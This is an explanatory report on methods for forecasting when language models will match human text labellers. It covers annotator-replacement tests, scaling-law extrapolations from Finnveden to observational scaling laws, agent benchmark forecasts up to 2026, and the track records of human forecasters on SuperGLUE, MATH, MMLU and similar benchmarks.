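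Stricter tests are meant to measure equivalence with people more directly. In one kind, researchers edit a text slightly in a way that should change its label, then check whether the model's answer changes too. In another, they search for texts that people label easily but the model gets wrong.

This objection is less persuasive for forecasts, because models and people have different weaknesses, and people will probably still be better at a few things long after models have become far better at most. Computers beat the best chess players in the 1990s, yet for many years a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone. A forecaster who counted computers as winning only once they were better in every position would have dated their victory at least 20 years too late. Many everyday services, such as spell checkers, are also worth having even though they make mistakes fairly often.

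For sorting a fixed collection of texts, the reply seems mostly right. The objection is strongest against benchmarks of general language understanding, whose labels nobody needs for their own sake. In applied work, only the texts in the collection matter, so a model that makes fewer serious mistakes on them is the better choice even if someone could invent a text to fool it. RAFT is closer to applied work because its test texts come from the same collection as its examples. It still has the problem of low human scores, which only a better human baseline would solve.

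### Testing whether a model can replace a labeller

An employer with a few hundred labelled texts can test a model on them instead of relying on a leaderboard. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human labellers on a particular task. The test requires at least three human labellers and usually 50 to 100 texts, but no reference labels.

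The test sets aside one labeller, *j*, at a time. For each text, it calculates the share of the remaining labellers who agree with the model and the share who agree with *j*. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the proportion of texts on which the model does at least as well as *j*, and $\rho_j^h$ the proportion on which *j* does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model wins against *j* if the data show with statistical significance that

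$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance *ε* reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert labellers, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the labellers after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Suppose three assistants label 100 abstracts, and the model does better than the first assistant on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.92. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model if it were really worse by the full allowance. With an allowance of 0.15, the *p*-value is about 0.008 and the model wins, but with an allowance of 0.1 it is about 0.09 and the model doesn't win. So the model can win against someone who slightly outperforms it, and the verdict depends on how much quality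 the employer would give up for a cheaper service.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results depended heavily on the human labellers. When the task was to name the relationship between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time, but it passed because any two crowd workers agreed only 33% of the time. When experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the labellers agreed, since anyone could help a model pass by hiring poor labellers.

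The basic version of the test is unsuitable for literature screening. If three of 100 papers are relevant and the assistants label all 100 correctly, a model that excludes everything ties with each assistant on 97 papers and loses on three. The difference is 0.03, well within any of the suggested allowances, so the model passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that weights each text by the rarity of its label. The three relevant papers then count as much as the other 97, the difference rises to 0.5, and the model fails.

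Another variant, suited to deciding whether to hire an assistant, compares how closely the model and several non-experts match one expert's labels on a small set of texts. To find out whether a model is better than people, and not just good enough for its price, researchers can use known correct answers and set *ε* to zero. Counting wins also guards against misleading averages. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

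The test requires the same people to label the same texts, which is often impossible with crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a procedure that ignores who gave which label. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with three human labels each, swaps one label per text for the model's, and measures how much agreement changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if agreement among the human labels is 0.6, it must stay above 0.56 after the swap.

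Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when each used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on eight of the 17 it attempted. The dataset mattered more than the model. All 11 text models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on the text dataset Loneliness. Agreement among the human labels for Loneliness was 0.90, and even the best model reduced it to 0.61. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made little difference overall, as the pass rate was 35% with them and 37% without.

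One image dataset had known correct answers, so the test itself could be checked against them. Of nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough for a verdict, though tasks with only two classes needed more. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the people.

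RAFT has five crowd labels for each of 100 texts, which is the kind of data this test needs. If a model passed the test on the complaints or semiconductor organisations tasks, which don't need a specialist, that would be a good reason to use it in place of a crowd worker.

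## Projecting scores from model size, loss and compute

After choosing a score and a human baseline, a forecaster has to estimate when models will reach that baseline. Language models improve fairly steadily as developers make them larger and train them on more text, so one way is to fit a curve to the scores of existing models and read off how large a model, or how much computation, it would take to match people.

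Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), published six months after GPT-3's release, projected scores on that model's benchmarks from model size, loss and compute. Most later methods keep his outline and change one or two steps.

### From benchmark scores to a price

Brown and colleagues had tested eight models, the largest of them GPT-3 itself, on about 50 benchmarks in 11 categories such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Raw scores on these benchmarks aren't comparable, since 50% is worthless on true-or-false questions but may be respectable on open ones. Finnveden therefore rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result:

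$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

"Chance" is what a model would get by answering at random or by always giving the most common answer. Finnveden put the maximum about five points above the human score where one existed. For example, if people get 90% on a set of true-or-false questions, a model that answers 74% correctly gets (74 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.53. He had no good data for translation, so he guessed the maximum.

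He averaged the results by category, not by benchmark. Arithmetic alone had ten benchmarks, and GPT-3's sudden gains on them had made overall progress seem to speed up.

Finnveden plotted these scores against each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3 gave "cat" a 12% probability after "The dog chased the", so if the text continued with "cat", the loss would be −ln 0.12, or about 2.1.

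He preferred loss to size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. That was far more text than the small models could use efficiently, so they were unusually good for their size. A curve fitted to size would therefore understate the benefit of making models larger. Using loss assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the benchmarks, even if one is large and the other is small but trained on more text.

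For each category, Finnveden fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the scores, with the logarithm of the loss on the horizontal axis. The S-curve has the form

$$\text{score} = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *z* changes in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. It rises slowly near 0, fastest at 0.5 and slowly again near 1. Finnveden expected the line to be too optimistic above about 90%, where progress usually slows. He thought the S-curve more sensible as a central estimate, but more likely to be too low than too high, because the scores so far looked quite straight.

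To work out what a lower loss would cost, he used a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. Researchers at OpenAI had published several of these earlier in 2020. Training takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), so for each target loss Finnveden chose the *N* and *D* with the smallest product. Under his scaling law, *D* then grows in proportion to $N^{0.74}$. A model ten times as large needs about 5.5 times as much text and 55 times as much computation.

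For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That costs about $1.3 million at Finnveden's assumed price of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. He estimated that scores close to the maximum would take at least 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, costing about $1 billion. He thought models would more likely than not reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's computation, for $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software might reduce that cost tenfold, and cheaper hardware could reduce it tenfold again within five to ten years.

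Finnveden called the important predictions "quite shaky". OpenAI's paper contained two slightly different sets of constants for the scaling law, and switching between them changed his compute estimates by a factor of two to five. Two of the paper's laws also contradicted each other beyond about a trillion parameters, so he had to decide which to trust.

Finnveden also estimated that if price rose in proportion to size, a large enough model would cost one cent per word it read. Screening a 250-word abstract would then cost $2.50, while RAFT's crowd workers, at $15 an hour and 80 seconds a label, cost about 33 cents. At that price, a model could match people's scores and still be too expensive to replace them, although Finnveden expected technical progress to reduce the cost substantially.

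### Arithmetic, scrambled letters and adversarial questions

Most categories improved at similar rates, but three did not fit a straight line. On arithmetic and on unscrambling the letters of words, the smaller models made no progress, and then scores rose very quickly. Finnveden explained that these are narrow tasks with a trick, and that once a model begins to learn the trick, it can soon apply it to nearly every question.

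The third exception was Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI), which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is consistent with a short description. Its creators built it in three rounds, each time training a model on the questions so far and then asking workers to write new ones that fooled it. This process selects for questions that are hard for language models, and only the full-sized GPT-3 began to improve on ANLI.

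These exceptions show a weakness of S-curves. When a model is still near the bottom of the curve, it is very hard to tell from noisy scores where the steep part will begin. Finnveden left all three categories out of his straight-line projections and also left ANLI out of the S-curves. This is a reason to be cautious when forecasting text classification tasks where current models barely beat always guessing the most common label, such as RAFT's systematic review inclusion.

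### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 on the same curves

In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden added its scores to his graph without refitting the curves. In May 2023 he added scores for PaLM-2 and GPT-4, using curves fitted to both GPT-3 and PaLM.

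| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading comprehension | Completing passages, working out what pronouns refer to, factual questions |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | School science questions | Everyday events | Working out what pronouns refer to, reading with arithmetic |

Both models' average scores were on the curve. PaLM-2 showed much the same pattern as PaLM. Finnveden had to infer PaLM-2's training compute from a leak to the press, and its average score fitted the plausible range for that compute.

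This is a good record for curves that Finnveden drew from eight models, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Google hadn't reported PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and training data. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. Finnveden had also expected two years of improvements in training methods to put PaLM above the curve, so landing exactly on it was mildly disappointing.

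By then, the scaling law itself had turned out to be wrong in an important way. In March 2022 DeepMind's paper on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Its own formula for the reducible loss, the part of the loss that better models can still remove, was

$$L_{\text{reducible}} = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

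For GPT-3, the size term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.25, so its reducible loss is 0.31. A model a quarter of GPT-3's size, trained on four times as much text, would take the same computation to train, but its reducible loss would be only 0.27. Forecasting from size alone would put these two models in the wrong order.

The correction implied faster progress for the same money. One commenter, extending the published graphs by eye, estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously needed 10²⁷. Finnveden doubted this, because his projection had already assumed that data would have to grow faster than those graphs implied. When he redid the projection in 2023 with Chinchilla's formula, he took it to mean that reaching 90% of the maximum score would take about ten times as much computation, and reaching 95% about 1,000 times as much.

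### A size projection for RAFT

The scores that Alex and colleagues published in September 2021 are enough for a simple projection of this kind. The calculation here is an illustration, not a published forecast, and it uses size instead of loss. GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 0.458, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.627. The gain for each tenfold increase in size is

$$\frac{0.627 - 0.458}{\log_{10}(175/1.6)} = \frac{0.169}{2.04} \approx 0.083$$

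The crowd workers' score of 0.735 was 0.108 higher than GPT-3's. To match it, a model would need about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-3, or about 3.5 trillion. If its training text grew as in Finnveden's method, training would take about 185 times as much computation as GPT-3 and cost about $240 million at his 2020 price.

GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, had an average score of 0.481, close to the 0.477 that the line gives for a model of that size. The agreement holds only for the average. GPT-Neo did worse than the smaller GPT-2 on four of the 11 tasks, including adverse drug effects, where it scored 0.452 and GPT-2 scored 0.600.

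Other reasonable choices give quite different answers:

| Version of the calculation | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Line through GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 3.5 trillion |
| Line through GPT-Neo and GPT-3 | 3.8 trillion |
| S-curve that levels off at 1 | 5.3 trillion |
| S-curve that levels off at 0.9, to allow for wrong labels | 8.7 trillion |
| Line, if the human baseline were 0.70 | 1.3 trillion |
| Line, if the human baseline were 0.77 | 9.3 trillion |

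With a different sample of texts, the human score could plausibly have fallen anywhere between the two alternative baselines. That chance variation alone changes the answer sevenfold.

The first model to pass the baseline did so within eight months and had 11 billion parameters. The line gives 0.53 for a model of that size, but Liu and colleagues' model scored 0.758. No version of the calculation comes close to this result, because they all vary only model size.

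The largest omission was the method used to adapt each model to the task. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 all used in-context learning, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had already received extra training on many other tasks.

Better prompts also added about 0.07 to GPT-3's score during tuning. At 0.083 per tenfold increase in model size, making the model seven times larger would add about as much.

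The slope of the line is also a doubtful measure of the effect of model size, because Alex and colleagues tuned the number of examples in the prompt for GPT-3 but not for GPT-2.

The projection could still be roughly right about the narrower question of how large a model like GPT-3 would have to be to match the crowd with the same style of prompt.

### How large the errors usually are

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this kind of projection more systematically. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, and the largest models used about 100,000 times as much training compute as the smallest. Epoch AI calculated each model's loss from its size and training data, then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the least training compute that could achieve it. This put models with different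 mixes of size and training data on a common scale.

Epoch AI then ran backtests, fitting S-curves to the scores of models with less scaled compute and comparing the predictions with the scores of models with more. The tests covered MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and BIG-Bench, a collection of varied language tasks.

For overall benchmark scores, the average error was six percentage points when predicting across a tenfold increase in compute, and errors grew for larger increases. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some errors were far larger, particularly on multiple-choice tasks. Predictions also failed when the only data came from models whose scores had barely begun to improve, as with Finnveden's arithmetic category.

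An error of six points may be large on RAFT. If scores rise by 0.083 per tenfold increase in model size, six points correspond to a factor of about five in the number of parameters. They are also more than half of the original 11-point gap to the crowd workers. A researcher who cares about one task, such as screening papers, faces larger errors than one who cares about the average across tasks.

These tests measured how well a curve extrapolates from smaller to larger models within the same general approach. They couldn't measure the chance that someone would find a better way to use an existing model, and such a discovery caused most of the error on RAFT.

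### Curves that can bend

One response to sudden jumps is a more flexible curve. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in scale removes the same share of the remaining error. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws together, with a smooth bend, or "break", between each one and the next. With one break, the formula is

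$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}} \cdot \frac{1}{\left(1 + (x/d_1)^{1/f_1}\right)^{c_1 f_1}}$$

Here *y* is the error, *x* is the scale (parameters, data or compute) and *a* is the error that no increase in scale will remove. The constant $c_0$ sets the initial rate of improvement. The break occurs at $d_1$, $c_1$ sets the change in the rate, and $f_1$ sets the sharpness, with a smaller $f_1$ giving a more sudden bend. Each further break adds another fraction like the last one to the product, with its own three constants. With no breaks, the formula reduces to an ordinary power law.

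Suppose *a* is 0, $c_0$ is 0.1, and there is one sharp break at 10 billion parameters with $c_1$ = 0.4. Each tenfold increase in size then cuts the error by 21% below the break and by 68% above it. A forecaster who had tested only models below 10 billion parameters would greatly overestimate the error of larger ones.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones on 20 language problems. They fitted each formula to the errors of models trained on less data, then used it to predict the errors of models trained on more. Their formula was the most accurate on 75% of the problems, and the next best formulas were each the most accurate on 10%. It was also the most accurate on seven of the ten problems that measured performance on specific tasks, not just text prediction.

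They acknowledged the formula's limits. In one experiment, they trained small models to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 training runs for each amount of data. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. To predict the later results accurately, they needed data from runs with at least 720 examples, well past this break. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed data from about 415. If a sharp break lies well beyond the largest existing model, no known method can predict performance after it.

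The formula also needs more data than a forecaster is likely to have. With one break it has six unknown constants, but RAFT had scores for only three models of different sizes that used the same method. Caballero and colleagues could predict GPT-3's results on some benchmarks from the seven smaller models, but on many others seven were too few. Finnveden had a similar worry when a commenter urged him to adopt the formula in 2023. He thought his data were too noisy to extend a line from the last few points. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for fitting scaling laws produce a single best estimate. Someone deciding whether to hire screeners also needs to know how far off that estimate could be.

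### Combining many families of models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses the shortage of comparable models. A single developer usually releases only three to five sizes of a model. Combining models from several developers gives more data points, but models trained with the same amount of compute perform differently depending on their data and training methods.

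Ruan and colleagues measured a model's general ability from its scores on standard benchmarks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, to 77 models from 21 families. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, while the other two emphasised reasoning and programming.

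If $S_m$ stands for model *m*'s values on these combinations, $C_m$ for its training compute and $E_m$ for its error on some new task, their method assumes

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

where $\sigma^{-1}$ undoes the S-curve. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families, because some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family, so all the models can contribute to one curve for the new task.

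To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. Their test tasks included subtraction, multiplication and unscrambling words, the kinds of task that did not fit Finnveden's pattern. With dozens of models instead of eight, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth S-curves, and models that did little better than chance were often enough to predict where the rise would come. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues also published predictions for models that did not yet exist. In September they found these predictions accurate for 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

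The method can also account for part of what the RAFT projection left out. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for models that answered mathematics problems directly and models that first wrote out their reasoning, and they correctly predicted that the benefit of reasoning would grow in stronger models. A forecaster could also fit one curve for in-context learning and another for few-shot fine-tuning. Someone would first have to try fine-tuning on several weaker models, and the forecaster would need many more RAFT scores than existed in 2021, although Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same results as 47.

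### Forecasts for agents and what happened by 2026

A forecaster using this approach can predict a new model's score on a difficult task only after testing the model on easier ones, so it doesn't supply a date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) added one by predicting general ability from a model's release date, then the benchmark score from general ability. They measured ability either by Ruan and colleagues' first component or by Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer on the website Chatbot Arena:

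$$\text{Elo} = c \cdot \text{date} + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e \cdot \text{Elo} + f)$$

They backtested six versions on 38 models and six benchmarks. The errors below are root-mean-square errors for the best models of each period. This measure gives extra weight to large misses, and an error of 0.1 corresponds to ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
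|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date probably predicted scores well because it reflects better training methods as well as greater compute. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues then used date and Elo to forecast the performance of agents on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real software faults, and Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. The forecasts assumed either a simple set-up, with basic tools and a plain prompt, or the best published set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up and 62% with the best one.

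| Benchmark and set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Score near that date | Forecast date for 90% | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 81% | March 2026 | 94% in April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 77% | January 2028 | 97% by September 2026 |
| Cybench, best | 66% | – | December 2026 | 100% in April 2026 |

The forecast for the best set-up on SWE-bench Verified was good. Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model above 80% in November 2025, with 80.9% according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini*. That was six points below the forecast for January. A comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* gives scores of 80.8% for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, about a month after the forecast date for 90%. The date was nearly right, but the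 smooth curve did not predict that scores would stay flat for months and then jump by 13 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls the improvement on many benchmarks "a striking leap". The commenter hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible, because faulty test questions seemed to put the ceiling well below 100%.

Progress on Cybench was much faster than forecast. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists a score of 100% for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029, so the result came at the start of that interval. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills, their interval for matching experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help much with planning.

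The forecast for simple set-ups was the least accurate. Models given only a command line had reached 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified by February 2026, according to results that Willison, a software developer, reported on his blog. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% with a simple agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 16 months before the forecast date for 90%. Pimpale and colleagues had used somewhat different tools, but that probably explains only part of the error. They had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they left out models trained to reason at length before answering, which were then new. Such models do some of the work that previously required an elaborate set-up.

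A model's score still depends on the test set-up, so it is hard to say what the score is at any given date. When Epoch AI upgraded the tools and token limits in its version of *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly, according to its change log. A forecast for text classification could be wrong for the same reason if it assumes that prompts and training methods will stay as they are today.

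## Projecting a date from past scores and from forecasters' judgement

The simplest projection plots the best score so far at each date, draws a line through the points and finds when it reaches the human baseline. The slope includes the combined effect of larger models, better prompts and new training methods, so the forecaster does not need figures for loss or compute. But the method assumes that this combined progress will continue at the same pace.

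### A line through two RAFT scores

Nobody seems to have published such a projection for RAFT, but it is easy to work out what one would have given. Alex and colleagues published GPT-3's score of 0.627 on 28 September 2021. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, reported 0.696 for a fine-tuned model on 26 November, 59 days later. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and *h* is the human baseline, the crossing date is

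$$t^* = t_2 + \frac{h - s_2}{s_2 - s_1}\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

The model scored 0.069 above GPT-3 and 0.039 below human level. At that rate of improvement, scores would reach human level 33 days later, on 29 December 2021. An S-curve through the same two points gives a date about three days after that.

The first published score above the baseline came in May 2022, more than four months after the projected date. The projected line was less accurate about the pace of progress than about the date. It reaches about 0.89 by mid-May, when the actual record was 0.758, and passes 1, a perfect score, in August 2022.

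Two points always fit a line exactly, so they can't show how far off the line might be. The result also depends on how the forecaster dates the first point. GPT-3 had been available since June 2020 and could probably have scored about 0.627 then if RAFT had existed. The table shows the effect of that choice, and the range where the human baseline could plausibly have fallen with a different sample of texts.

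| Human baseline | Crossing date, with GPT-3's score dated September 2021 | Crossing date, with GPT-3's score dated June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Late November 2021 | Late December 2021 |
| 0.735 | Late December 2021 | September 2022 |
| 0.77 | Late January 2022 | June 2023 |

Neither way of dating the score is clearly right. Progress can look too fast in the first weeks of a new benchmark because people are trying methods that already exist. Schick and Schütze used a method and a language model that were both older than RAFT. But a forecaster who moves GPT-3's score back to 2020 for this reason should also move Schick and Schütze's score back, which makes the line steeper again.

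Records also rise in steps. The best published score stayed at 0.696 for more than five months, then jumped by 0.062. A forecaster who redrew the line on 30 April 2022, only weeks before the actual crossing and with the record still at 0.696, would have moved the projected crossing to late August.

### The SuperGLUE question

People can also forecast by judgement, weighing trends against whatever else they know. No dated forecast about RAFT itself has turned up. Alex and colleagues thought it would take advances to pass the crowd workers, but they gave no date, so nobody can score that prediction.

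The closest recorded forecast is about SuperGLUE, the academic benchmark from which RAFT borrowed its procedure for measuring human performance. SuperGLUE averages scores on a set of language-understanding tasks, and its human baseline is 89.8. In mid-2020 GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. It got 92% on choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, but on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences it got 49.4%, which Brown and colleagues described as random chance.

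Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, opened the question *When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE?* on 14 August 2020. The 47 forecasters' combined median was 30 June 2023. The middle half of their distribution ran from 23 June 2022 to 6 March 2025, and they gave a 4.4% chance to a date after 4 August 2030.

Metaculus closed the question, written by the user isinlor, to new predictions at the end of 2021. The median predicted date has long passed, but the question was still unresolved in November 2025, so the forecast had not been scored. Its scheduled resolution date was 31 December 2029.

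Published few-shot scores rose slowly at first. Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, reached 76.0 with 32 labelled examples per task, and *Instance-aware Prompt Learning for Language Understanding and Generation* (2022) reported 76.6. The 2022 score was 4.8 points above GPT-3's, a gain that took 20 months, and 13.2 points below the human score. A straight line from GPT-3 through the 2022 result would reach the human score in the summer of 2026, three years after the forecasters' median.

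This line is probably too pessimistic, because both results came from a model with about 0.1% as many parameters as GPT-3. They show what better training did for a small model, and a larger one might have scored much higher. The score of 76.0 also may not count, because the way it was obtained breaks the rules of the true few-shot setting. Tam and colleagues used SuperGLUE's full development set, a separate collection of labelled examples, to choose a setting and decide which version of the trained model to keep.

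A much stronger model, GPT-4, existed by the median date. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gave few-shot scores on several academic benchmarks, but not on SuperGLUE. GPT-4 beat the best models trained specifically for the test on all but one of the reported benchmarks. Models with such training had already passed SuperGLUE's human baseline, so GPT-4 might well have passed it too. A forecast about a benchmark can be checked only if people keep running the benchmark, and developers have little reason to do so once it is easy for their models.

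Forecasts for models that could use SuperGLUE's full training data have resolved, and they erred in both directions. In Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), 74 forecasters gave an 85% chance that a model would average at least 90 by that month, but none did. Barnett (2020), in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, then asked when a model would reach the human score, which is slightly below 90. The median answer was 11 March 2021, but a model reached that score on 30 December 2020. According to Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast dates began only four days before the model reached it.

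The most accurate forecast came from a Metaculus question from December 2020, in which 71 people forecast the best score as of 14 June 2021. They predicted 90.5, and the actual score was 90.4. This was also the easiest forecast, because the record was already about 90 while the question was open. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) listed the record as 90.3 and cautioned that a model with a higher average than people had not necessarily passed them on every task.

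The few-shot forecasters also expected better methods to help more than a projection from model size would suggest. In Metaculus' *How many parameters (in billions) is needed to achieve superhuman few-shot performance* (2020), the median was 107 billion, well below GPT-3's 175 billion. The middle half ran from 25 billion to 627 billion, and the forecasters gave nearly a 20% chance to a model with fewer than 20 billion parameters. This question is also unresolved, but the first model above the human baseline on RAFT had 11 billion parameters, so the forecasters were right to take small models seriously.

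### How forecasters did on MATH and MMLU

Forecasts for two other benchmarks have a clearer track record. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of the exam questions that Epoch AI used in its backtests. In 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. Most of the increase came from Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7%.

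Some forecasters did better in the next round. By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell comfortably within the range that Metaculus forecasters had thought likely a year earlier. Hypermind's forecasters had again been far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the estimated 74.2% that combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given.

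The researcher who commissioned the Hypermind forecasts also made his own in July 2022 and published his reasoning. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement, including more fine-tuning data, better prompts and better ways of choosing among several answers from the same model, and estimated what each might add. He found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 19. Most of his sources contributed, but he had forgotten that developers usually also train larger models on more data. The same exercise would have helped with RAFT in September 2021, when the GPT-3 baseline did not use fine-tuning or other permitted methods.

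The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested a larger group. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects of the questions and others superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting. They exchanged arguments and tried to persuade one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what later happened in AI:

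| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters did so more severely. In their first-round forecasts, made around the time Minerva reached 50% on MATH, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%.

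The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So their caution seems to be specific to AI, and a forecaster might reasonably move a judgemental date for an AI benchmark somewhat earlier. It is hard to tell how much earlier, because the four outcomes are not independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and because the SuperGLUE forecast of 2019 was wrong in the other direction.

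The tournament also compared participants with simple rules. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This only modestly supports extrapolating benchmark scores, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

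### ForecastBench: a projected date and its outcome

Researchers seldom predict when language models will match people, publish the date, and then test it on the same benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute did so with ForecastBench, which measures how well language models forecast real events. The task differs from text classification, but the projection method is the same.

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and inflation rates. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The score is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

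$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. ForecastBench also adjusts scores for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

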